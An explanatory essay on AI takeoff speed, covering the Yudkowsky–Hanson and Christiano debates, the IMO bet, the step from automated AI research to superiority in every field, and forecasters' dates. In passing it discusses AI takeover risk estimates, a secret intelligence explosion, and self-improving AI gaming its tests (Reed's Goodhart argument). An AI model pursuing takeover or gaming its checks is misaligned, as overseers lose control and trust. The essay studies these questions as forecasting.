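Yudkowsky thought one AI project would pull ahead of the rest. Chimpanzees fell further behind our ancestors because they couldn't copy our ancestors' genes, and he expected AI projects to be too different, and too secretive, to copy each other easily. If improvement were fast enough, the leader could turn a seven-day head start into permanent control. He conceded that open-source chess programs had moved him towards Hanson's view, since their developers had improved them faster by pooling ideas.

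They also disagreed about method. Hanson based his forecast on earlier accelerations in economic growth, such as the one that followed the invention of agriculture. Yudkowsky objected that the inventor Ray Kurzweil found it just as obvious to extrapolate from the steady improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky argued that when people get different answers from different precedents, they need to examine the causes of growth instead.

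Events since then have supported parts of both views. Yudkowsky regards the broad abilities of GPT-3, an early large language model, as a defeat for Hanson, who had expected AI to advance one field at a time. But Amodei has said that one American company's lead over another is rarely more than a few months. The companies also use similar designs and depend on huge purchases of chips, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a single project getting far ahead of the rest.

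### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, so that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

Christiano argued in 2018 that someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, because the worse version would already be very valuable. AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year would probably come years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. Heavy investment would also use up the easy breakthroughs, leaving few chances for a sudden leap. He thinks the example of chimpanzees is misleading because evolution never selected them for science or engineering, whereas AI developers want their systems to be useful and will add general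 abilities as soon as these start to help.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are extremely rare. AI Impacts still considers the question open.

Gradual progress can still be very fast. In a discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano imagined AI that doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year, about as long as the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*.

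Yudkowsky replied in that discussion that smooth improvement in a technology doesn't guarantee smooth effects. A nuclear reactor behaves very differently when k, its neutron multiplication factor, is 1.001 instead of 0.999. He also argued that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. And he expected regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes far longer. World output could therefore stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

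He also doubted that investors would find every profitable approach in time. The decisive system could be an odd prototype that few people had thought worth funding, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano answered that such surprises happen in neglected fields. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, made a large leap because a big laboratory had entered a field of small teams. Such leaps would be less likely in an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

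Christiano mainly objected that Yudkowsky's view led to few predictions that anyone could check before the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would mostly forecast the near future by extending existing trends. Christiano wasn't certain of his own view, and put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his economic test, at about 30%.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

They did find one prediction to disagree about. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded the chance each gave of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem.

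In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Yudkowsky's prediction was therefore closer on the gold medal, although one commenter doubted that OpenAI's result met the bet's exact conditions. Christiano did better on the hardest problem, the sixth.

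The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement. By the scoring rule in Christiano's post, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. The expert forecasters whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite did worse than both men, giving it a 2.3% chance.

The bet tested how soon AI would reach a certain level, not whether it would get there in a jump. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, describes fairly steady progress, from problems that take top humans about 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, then 10, and finally about 100 minutes. Christiano expects that kind of progress, though it came earlier than he predicted. But *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's claim that it used general-purpose techniques instead of a system built for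 the contest. Such broad ability fits Yudkowsky's view better.

### How does each side read the progress of 2025 and 2026?

METR has found that the length of task AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially for years, as Christiano's argument predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this growth looks gradual but are not reassured. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to form a visible colony, and only hours more to cover the dish. Smooth growth so far also doesn't rule out a threshold later.

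AI's effect on research can also be read both ways. In 2021 Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would be replaced by slightly better ones, which would speed up coding a great deal before anything drastic happened. That has largely come true. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up while people were still directing the research. But someone who expects thresholds could point to the possible jump with the Mythos model.

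Christiano's economic prediction is more doubtful. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, and at that rate it would be only about 13% larger in 2028 than in 2024. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and output then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by his test, even if AI had improved steadily beforehand.

Yudkowsky's central claim has not yet had a comparable test, because no AI has improved itself without people directing the work. In 2013 he said that a self-improving AI would either get stuck or break through. He was describing systems working alone, so today's partial speedups, in which people supply whatever the AI lacks, don't contradict him. But they show that partial automation can last long enough for outsiders to measure it. A belief in gradual takeoff also doesn't imply distant dates. Christiano, who holds that belief, said in November 2026 that he saw a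 high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

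## How far is it from automated AI research to superiority in every field?

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could do all the work of the best AI researchers and still be a mediocre lawyer or drug designer. To become a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), it would have to match the best people at nearly all cognitive work. *AI 2027*'s forecast accounted for the spread to other fields with a guess about how many skills carry over.

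Greenblatt has since estimated this step more directly in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The estimate starts from "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Human researchers may still contribute at parity, so it comes before an SAR. If parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt's median estimate is that TED-AI follows about 1.75 years later.

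Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, twice the 1.75-year figure, mainly because medians can't simply be added or subtracted. The 1.75-year figure also leaves out cases where parity comes after 2035, when Greenblatt would expect a slower takeoff.

### How ability could spread quickly

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that the step could be short because automated researchers could probably develop much better learning methods quickly. Such methods must be possible, because a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its cars. The automated researchers could develop a method on practice tasks they generate themselves, and test whether an AI that had learned law could then learn drug discovery from little extra data. An efficient way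 of learning would work for both fields, even though knowing law is little help in medicine. A small sample of real work might then be enough to confirm that the method also works in the physical world.

Davidson also expects companies to buy whatever data they still lack. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to doubt this. He suspected that AI would need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field, according to a quote in Transformer. But in November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

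Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school contest problems. In 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, though it did not show that it could ask deep new questions or found new branches of the subject. Patel argues that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, because AI companies care mainly about whether a method works.

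This is good evidence that an SAR could arrive soon. It is weaker evidence about the next step, because a proof or a training run is much easier to check than a business strategy. For that step, Patel relies on automated research making a great deal of progress in one year.

### Work that is easy to check is far ahead

Greenblatt estimated that, as of March 2026, public models could complete half of the software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, even when the tasks would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. These tasks were about 20 times as long as the METR tasks that the models could complete half the time. At that ratio, an AI that can handle a day's work on METR's tasks can handle a month's work on these. Greenblatt had expected a ratio of only about four, and now thinks it could be well over 100.

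An AI with a good test can find its own mistakes and try again. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checking, it has a 0.6% chance of getting them all right. If a test catches every mistake and the AI gets up to three independent attempts at each step, the chance rises to 99%. If the test catches only half the mistakes, the chance is about 7%.

Easy checking also helps during training, because a company can automatically reward an AI for correct work. Some tasks can be checked for training but not by the AI while it works. A court's ruling, for example, can eventually show whether a legal strategy worked, but an AI can't consult the ruling while it is still drafting the case. Greenblatt thinks AI performs worse on such tasks than on tasks it can check itself, and that this drop is larger than the further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone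 to check. If so, the larger drop affects much professional work.

Greenblatt's own trials fit this pattern. On two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years, an AI system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, where it had to improve something already well optimised, it made only a few days to just over a week of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

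Greenblatt also finds that AI's judgement improves much more slowly than its ability to work independently, and carries over poorly from one field to another. This may be because judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, except in fields where companies train AI intensively. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. This is evidence against AI quickly becoming superior in other fields with today's methods, though Davidson expects automated researchers to invent better ones.

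The finding still led Greenblatt to forecast earlier dates. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 nearly doubled, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Someone could accept that change and also expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to take longer, because results are easier to measure in AI research than in most other work.

An SAR would, however, already have solved part of the problem. Most AI research is hard to check, since many experiments are expensive and interpreting the results takes judgement. An SAR must therefore have acquired good judgement in at least one difficult field. If it did so through a better general way of learning, other fields could follow within months, but if it needed years of practice on AI research in particular, it would have to start again in law and medicine.

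### How much one assumption about judgement matters

Ron Bodkin's model, the variant of the AI Futures Project's November forecast described earlier, shows how much slow progress in judgement could matter. It is one person's sketch, built with help from Claude Fable 5.2.

In Bodkin's main scenario, AI improves more slowly at recognising which research gains have real value than at predicting which will persist at full scale. For example, a new training method might raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful.

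If AI's judgement of value improves by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 3 for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model's date for TED-AI moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That is 27 months after Bodkin published the model in November 2026, instead of 7.

At the slower rate, gaining 3 standard deviations takes six years' worth of progress instead of one. The delay is only 20 months because other improvements keep speeding up research, so each year's worth of progress takes less calendar time. Compute in the model also grows about 2.8-fold a year in both cases.

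Some of the 20 months would fall before the SAR, since recognising valuable results is part of AI research. Both rates describe judgement only in AI research, and judgement could improve even more slowly in fields where AI gets less practice.

### Can AI learn other fields inside a data centre?

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, expects the step from automated AI research to superiority in every field to be long, mainly because the AI would lack practice. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he predicts that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at tests without becoming much better at the work they are meant to represent. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

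Reed starts from the uneven abilities of today's models. AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at tic-tac-toe, which suggests to him that it gets good at whatever it has practised. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI. By Reed's account, one engineer there spends about a week on each environment, and each environment fixes one observed failure in a leading model. If progress depends on such repairs, automating AI research won't suddenly bring progress in everything else.

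Reed argues that the data needed to train an AI doesn't exist for most jobs. Programmers left a vast record of code on the internet, but people in other jobs mostly left descriptions of their work and advice about it. Training an AI on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A method that learned a hundred times more from each example would not help much where there are no examples.

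Automated researchers might try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that they could tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Even a good simulation also can't provide information that doesn't exist until people act, such as exactly what customers will pay for a new product.

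One reply is that an SAR needn't learn every job in advance, because it could develop an AI that learns very quickly once it starts work. Reed answers that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find the best learning method. Davidson thinks digital tasks are varied enough for this, with a little real work as a final check. The length of the step depends heavily on how much real work is needed, which neither has shown.

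Collecting the data could take a long time even with plenty of money. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He suspects that a company would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that such setbacks would lengthen takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies. He told Transformer that expertise is also the bottleneck in building these environments. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, his company needs expert attackers, and only a limited number are available to hire.

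Reed makes a strong case that an isolated AI company would struggle to produce a TED-AI. But companies aren't isolated, and their models are already used in many fields, so the models will get some of the practice they need before an SAR exists. If AI research is automated late, they will have had more of that practice, and the step to TED-AI could be shorter. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, early dates tend to go with short gaps.

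Transformer reports that sceptics think the remaining advances might take five years, 20 years or longer, while optimists expect the world to start changing within months of full automation. If an SAR arrived at the end of 2027, the world would start changing in 2028 on the optimists' view, while the remaining advances might not come until the 2030s or 2040s on the sceptics' view.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

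Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor expect an even more gradual change. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and the industrial revolution, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They argue that new technology changes the economy only as fast as people can build products around it, adopt them and reorganise their work. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric power, and took 40 years to redesign their factories to take advantage of it.

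Narayanan and Kapoor think this also limits how fast AI can learn consequential work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but took over two decades because they had to be safe enough at each stage before they could drive more widely. Drug testing and economic policy have comparable limits, since experiments on people are slow and mistakes do harm.

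Narayanan developed the argument in a July 2026 lecture, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He separates self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence, and argues that none of them automatically leads to another. An AI company might automate its research and still be unable to cure cancer, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

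Slow trials would delay cures, but they wouldn't necessarily delay TED-AI. A TED-AI only has to design and interpret trials as well as the best experts, who also have to wait for the results. Narayanan thinks of superintelligence as power to change the world, which is a later and harder milestone than ability. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) likewise proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Someone using such a measure could accept a TED-AI date of 2028 and still call the takeoff slow.

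Some of Narayanan's other points concern ability. He expects AI to keep doing better at work that is easy to check, and thinks nobody yet knows how to test creativity well. His team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically. Reliability, which includes succeeding consistently at the same task and recognising one's own failures, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. A company couldn't hand over a whole job to an AI that failed unpredictably, even if its average score were high.

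In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude was leading, which had risen from under 1% in February to over 26% in August. He predicted that even if AI took over every task that people can specify clearly, people would still have to do essential work between those tasks. An SAR would have to do that work too, so if he is right, these figures make the SAR look closer than it is.

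### Replies from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to install official AI tools, but 76% of doctors in one survey said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against reading too much into such figures, because 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

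For takeoff, the most important users are the AI companies, which can immediately use a new model in their own research. This answers the argument about adoption only up to the SAR. If progress beyond the SAR needs practice in hospitals and courts, the pace of adoption there matters again.

The authors respond to the point about practice by arguing that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns so inefficiently. They see no reason why it should always need more data than people do, or why human efficiency should be the limit. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a better learner could get more out of them. But many conversations don't record what happened next, which is the missing feedback Reed has in mind. For example, a doctor who asks about a treatment plan may never report whether the patient recovered.

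They also dispute that people are close to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance plays such a large part. The reply is that the best human forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s, so there is little reason to think they have reached the limit. A limit near human level would hardly delay TED-AI, which only has to match the experts, but it could prevent superintelligence (ASI) in some fields, because an ASI has to be far better than the experts.

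### What the two groups agree on

The two groups met at a workshop in July 2025 and tried for two days to find a strong disagreement about the near future, but found none. In November 2025, they published 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. Strong AGI means AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply. This is close to a TED-AI. Until then, they expect that when AI takes over one part of research, another will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up without exploding. Both agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all.

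Narayanan and Kapoor think AI superior in every field would take a long cycle of use in the real world, while *AI 2027* predicts that a company will build it in the lab through automated research. Both sides agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

Some of the shared predictions have held up poorly. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but it can already do so in mathematics. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but *AI 2027* now gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor have not revised their view in the same way, though they had already conceded that self-improving AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

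Someone can also doubt that this step will be fast without ruling it out. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

The two groups planned to develop measurements that would show early which of them was right. One useful test would give successive models a profession they had not been trained for and record how much real work each had to do before it matched the experts. If that amount fell quickly from model to model, Davidson's short step would become more likely. Reed's long step would become more likely if the amount stayed roughly constant while scores on digital tasks kept rising.

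## Are disagreements about dates really disagreements about takeoff speed?

Ten years ago, arguments about the risks of AI were mainly about when human-level AI would arrive. Some people thought it was over a century away, and others thought it might take only 20 years. By February 2026, many people who weren't very worried about AI also expected AGI within five or ten years, and some thought it already existed. Cotra argued that month that the old disagreement was still there. Many of the least worried people give a very early date for AGI and a very late date for AI transforming the world, so they expect a very slow takeoff.

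### Years of progress per calendar year

Cotra finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to measure takeoff between them, and proposes measuring it by progress in physical technology, including fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how much progress these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. That progress is measured in years of progress at the average pace of the past 20 years.

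On the fast-takeoff view, technology at first advances not much faster than it would with people alone, because the rapid improvement is all in software. Within months AI is far beyond human level. It then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. Two hundred years of progress in three months, for example, would be 800 times the human rate.

On the slow-takeoff view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating pace, but only after machines have taken over the physical work of producing AI, including making chips. Physical technology then speeds up before AI can do all the science, and the world takes years to become unrecognisable.

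Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff. They expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it near its current pace when it would otherwise have slowed. Some expect AI to add half a percentage point to economic growth.

The yardstick makes some scattered forecasts comparable. For example, the tenfold speedup that Amodei suggested for biology is far above "no takeoff" and far below the fast view.

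Cotra's yardstick also measures more than the gap between an early milestone and superintelligence (ASI). *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third. Two forecasters who both expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2028 and ASI in 2029 have the same takeoff speed in the sense used so far. But if one expects physical technology to speed up tenfold by 2030 and the other by 2045, they are 15 years apart on Cotra's yardstick.

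The outside world could delay either step. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two such delays in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: developers must wait for data from real use, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes. If AI needs that data to become superintelligent, the gap gets longer. If it needs the data only to build useful products, only the effects of superintelligence are delayed.

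Cotra also warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to use the term for something mild, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last. Suppose two people both expect an SAR in 2030, a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in 2031 and ASI in 2032. One already calls the coding agents of 2026 AGI, while the other reserves the term for TED-AI. The first will describe a six-year takeoff from AGI to ASI and the second a one-year takeoff, even though they expect the same systems in the same years.

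### How to split a disagreement

For any two forecasters, the difference between their dates for superintelligence has three parts:

difference in ASI dates = difference in first-milestone dates + difference in gaps + differences in definition or statistic.

A comparison of two forecasts should start by converting both to the same milestones and the same statistic. Subtracting the difference in their first-milestone dates from the difference in their final dates then gives the difference in the time they expect between those milestones. A later first milestone can be offset by a shorter time to the last one, so two people can agree on the final date while disagreeing about both.

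*AI 2027* shows how far apart two dates can be when one is near the mode and the other is a median. Its superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that nearly everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The gap of about three years between Lifland's median and the scenario comes entirely from this difference in what the dates represent. Company statements that something "could" happen by a certain year are even harder to compare, because "could" might mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance.

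The table applies the test to several pairs, using TED-AI as the final milestone where a forecaster gives no date for ASI. Most forecasters publish a median date for each milestone but no median for the time between milestones, so "gap" here means the difference between two median dates.

| Pair | Difference in final date | From the first milestone | From the gap | Definition or statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
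| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Lifland about 4 years later | About 2 years | About 2 years | Same |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, April 2026 | Greenblatt somewhat later | Greenblatt earlier | Greenblatt longer | Same, but Greenblatt gave only the directions |
| Lifland, April 2025 and January 2026 | About 3.5 years later | About 2.5 years | About 1 year | After allowing for an easier first milestone |
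| Patel, early 2026 and November 2026 | At least 2 to 5 years earlier | No split possible | No split possible | "By 2030" may be later than his median |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts and AI Futures Project | Experts about 22 years later | No split possible | No split possible | Experts' milestone is easier |
| Erdil and Kokotajlo, November 2026 | About 20% against over 50% before 2029 | No split possible | The main difference, according to Erdil | Probabilities instead of dates |

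In April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were mid-2028 for an automated coder (AC) and about mid-2029 for TED-AI. Lifland's were mid-2030 and about mid-2033. Kokotajlo's medians were about one year apart and Lifland's about three, which accounts for half of their roughly four-year disagreement about TED-AI.

Greenblatt wrote that spring that his views were close to Lifland's, but with an earlier date for the AC and a later one for TED-AI. That implies more than three years between his two medians. Greenblatt therefore expected a slower takeoff than Lifland, but comparing only their TED-AI dates would miss this because those dates were close.

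Lifland's own forecasts show why milestones need to be defined before their dates are compared. In April 2025 he put the SC in 2030 and TED-AI a year later. By January 2026 he had the AC in early 2032 and TED-AI in January 2035. An AC is easier to build than an SC and comes about a year earlier in the AI Futures Project's model. Adjusted for that difference, his first milestone moved later by about two and a half years, and the gap between it and TED-AI grew by about one year. Without the adjustment, the milestone would seem to have moved by about a year and a half and the gap to have grown by about two years.

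### The expert panel

The largest disagreement in the table is also the hardest to split. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

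Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians are around the start of that year. The 22-year difference understates the disagreement, because matching top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The experts' figure also leaves out any chance of the milestone coming after 2100. But the experts answered before the summer's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. Their figure was about 17 to 21 years later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's April forecasts.

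The published medians don't include a date for automated AI research, so we can't tell how much of the 22 years is due to takeoff, though it would be surprising if all of it were. An expert who accepted an SAR in 2027 and still said 2050 would have to expect chip growth to stall or AI to be very slow at learning other fields, because the earlier calculations with a growing chip supply gave at most 7.5 years from SAR to ASI. Most of the panel probably expects research automation much later than 2027 too.

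Recent forecasting records are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well. This record helps in judging dates for the first milestone, but not in judging who is right about the gap after it, because nobody has reached that milestone yet.

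### Patel's reasons for expecting superintelligence by 2030

Patel's earlier estimate of most of a decade implied superintelligence in roughly 2032 to 2035 or later. The new date is 2030 because Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every other field soon afterwards.

Some of his reasons concern the first date. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This is evidence of how much they rely on AI, though spending can grow faster than the benefit. Patel also thinks AI research suits today's models because much of it consists of patiently combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Researchers were already using attention, its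 core mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

His other reasons concern the gap. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) points out that GPT-6 is still a narrow system, which can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. Yet it does almost everything much better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between those two models, and the resulting AI to be general in the way people are. The models came out in 2020 and 2026, so this would be about six times the average pace of those years. METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled so far.

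One critic objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building a general AI, and that a badly chosen measure is easy to game. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures of general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. New learning methods also tend to work on problems far removed from the ones they were developed for. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

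The critic also asked where the data would come from. Patel paid for a study in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly because AI researchers filtered it better and generated synthetic examples, which they can do without knowing much about other fields. This supports a short gap for pretraining, but it doesn't resolve Reed's objection that many jobs leave no record of the work to filter.

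Patel gave no date for automated research before November, so the table can't show how much each of the two parts contributed to his change of mind. His account suggests that both changed. Mathematics and the METR report led him to expect the first milestone sooner, and he also gave up the view that AI would need vast numbers of expert examples in each field.

### Christiano's early dates

Christiano argued for years that takeoff would be gradual, against Yudkowsky's view that it could be sudden. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the same period closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if the companies went ahead at full speed. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

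*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as worrying most, in the short term, about the automation of AI development, which he expects to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour going into AI research.

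These odds are close to the AI Futures Project's. Christiano's one in three is for a more demanding milestone and a slightly shorter period than the project's 35% to 65%. So people who believe in gradual progress don't have to expect late dates or even a long gap. Christiano uses "gradual" to mean that slightly weaker systems come first, and they could come only weeks or months earlier.

In Christiano's 2021 illustration, AI keeps doubling the speed of research at ever shorter intervals, and the whole series takes a year. If METR's doubling at Anthropic in October 2026 counts as the first step, the series ends around October 2027. That is consistent with his present forecast, but it is weak evidence that he is right, because he offered the intervals only as an example.

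### How much of the dispute is about the gap?

Several of the best-informed sceptics fit Cotra's description. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, fully expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. Experiments would become far easier, but in Lambert's view this wouldn't make the models dramatically different. Moving Lambert's date for automated engineering forward by two years would hardly affect the rest of the forecast, because Lambert expects little to follow from that milestone.

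Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, also locates the disagreement after research automation. In Patel's November discussion, Erdil said the main difference from both Kokotajlo and Christiano was how much each believed in a software intelligence explosion. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and thinks the evidence is too weak to support more. The test works for probabilities too, with multiplication in place of addition:

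chance of an explosion by a given date = chance that AI automates research in time × chance that progress then accelerates strongly.

If both men gave automation a 75% chance of coming in time, an overall chance of 15% for Erdil would imply a 20% chance of strong acceleration given automation, and 55% for Kokotajlo would imply 73%. Kokotajlo considers full automation in 2027 slightly more likely than not. The 75% is an assumption because Erdil's figure isn't available, but using the same figure for both men attributes their disagreement to acceleration, which Erdil describes as the main difference.

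The revisions of 2025 and 2026, however, suggest that disagreements about dates are more about when the first milestone arrives than about takeoff speed. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates, it mostly moved the first milestone. In 2026, Greenblatt also moved to earlier dates, largely for the same kind of reason. According to Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again. All three results are evidence about coding. Mowshowitz expects a TED-AI or ASI to follow quickly once there is an SAR, so the disagreement with the AI Futures Project about 2027 concerns when the SAR will arrive.

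People can also disagree about the date of the first milestone while expecting the same test results, because some trust benchmarks less than others do. The less someone thinks a coding test resembles real work, the less a high score brings forward their date for the AC. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company that builds training environments. Expected test results do differ too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

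Tadepalli says the METR report contains no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. He also has doubts about the size of AI's current speedup, and these would put the SAR later. One reason is that Google DeepMind's public models have nearly caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although six months earlier the company seemed far behind and its internal models were probably weaker. If AI's help were already decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead.

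### When the two parts can't be separated

Subtracting the date of research automation from the date of ASI can suggest that two people disagree about takeoff speed when they don't. Suppose they both believe that takeoff will last one year if research automation comes in 2028, and three years if it comes in 2032. One expects automation in 2028 and therefore ASI in 2029. The other expects automation in 2032 and ASI in 2035. Subtraction would put two of the six years between their ASI dates down to a disagreement about takeoff speed, but if automation arrived in 2028, both would expect ASI in 2029.

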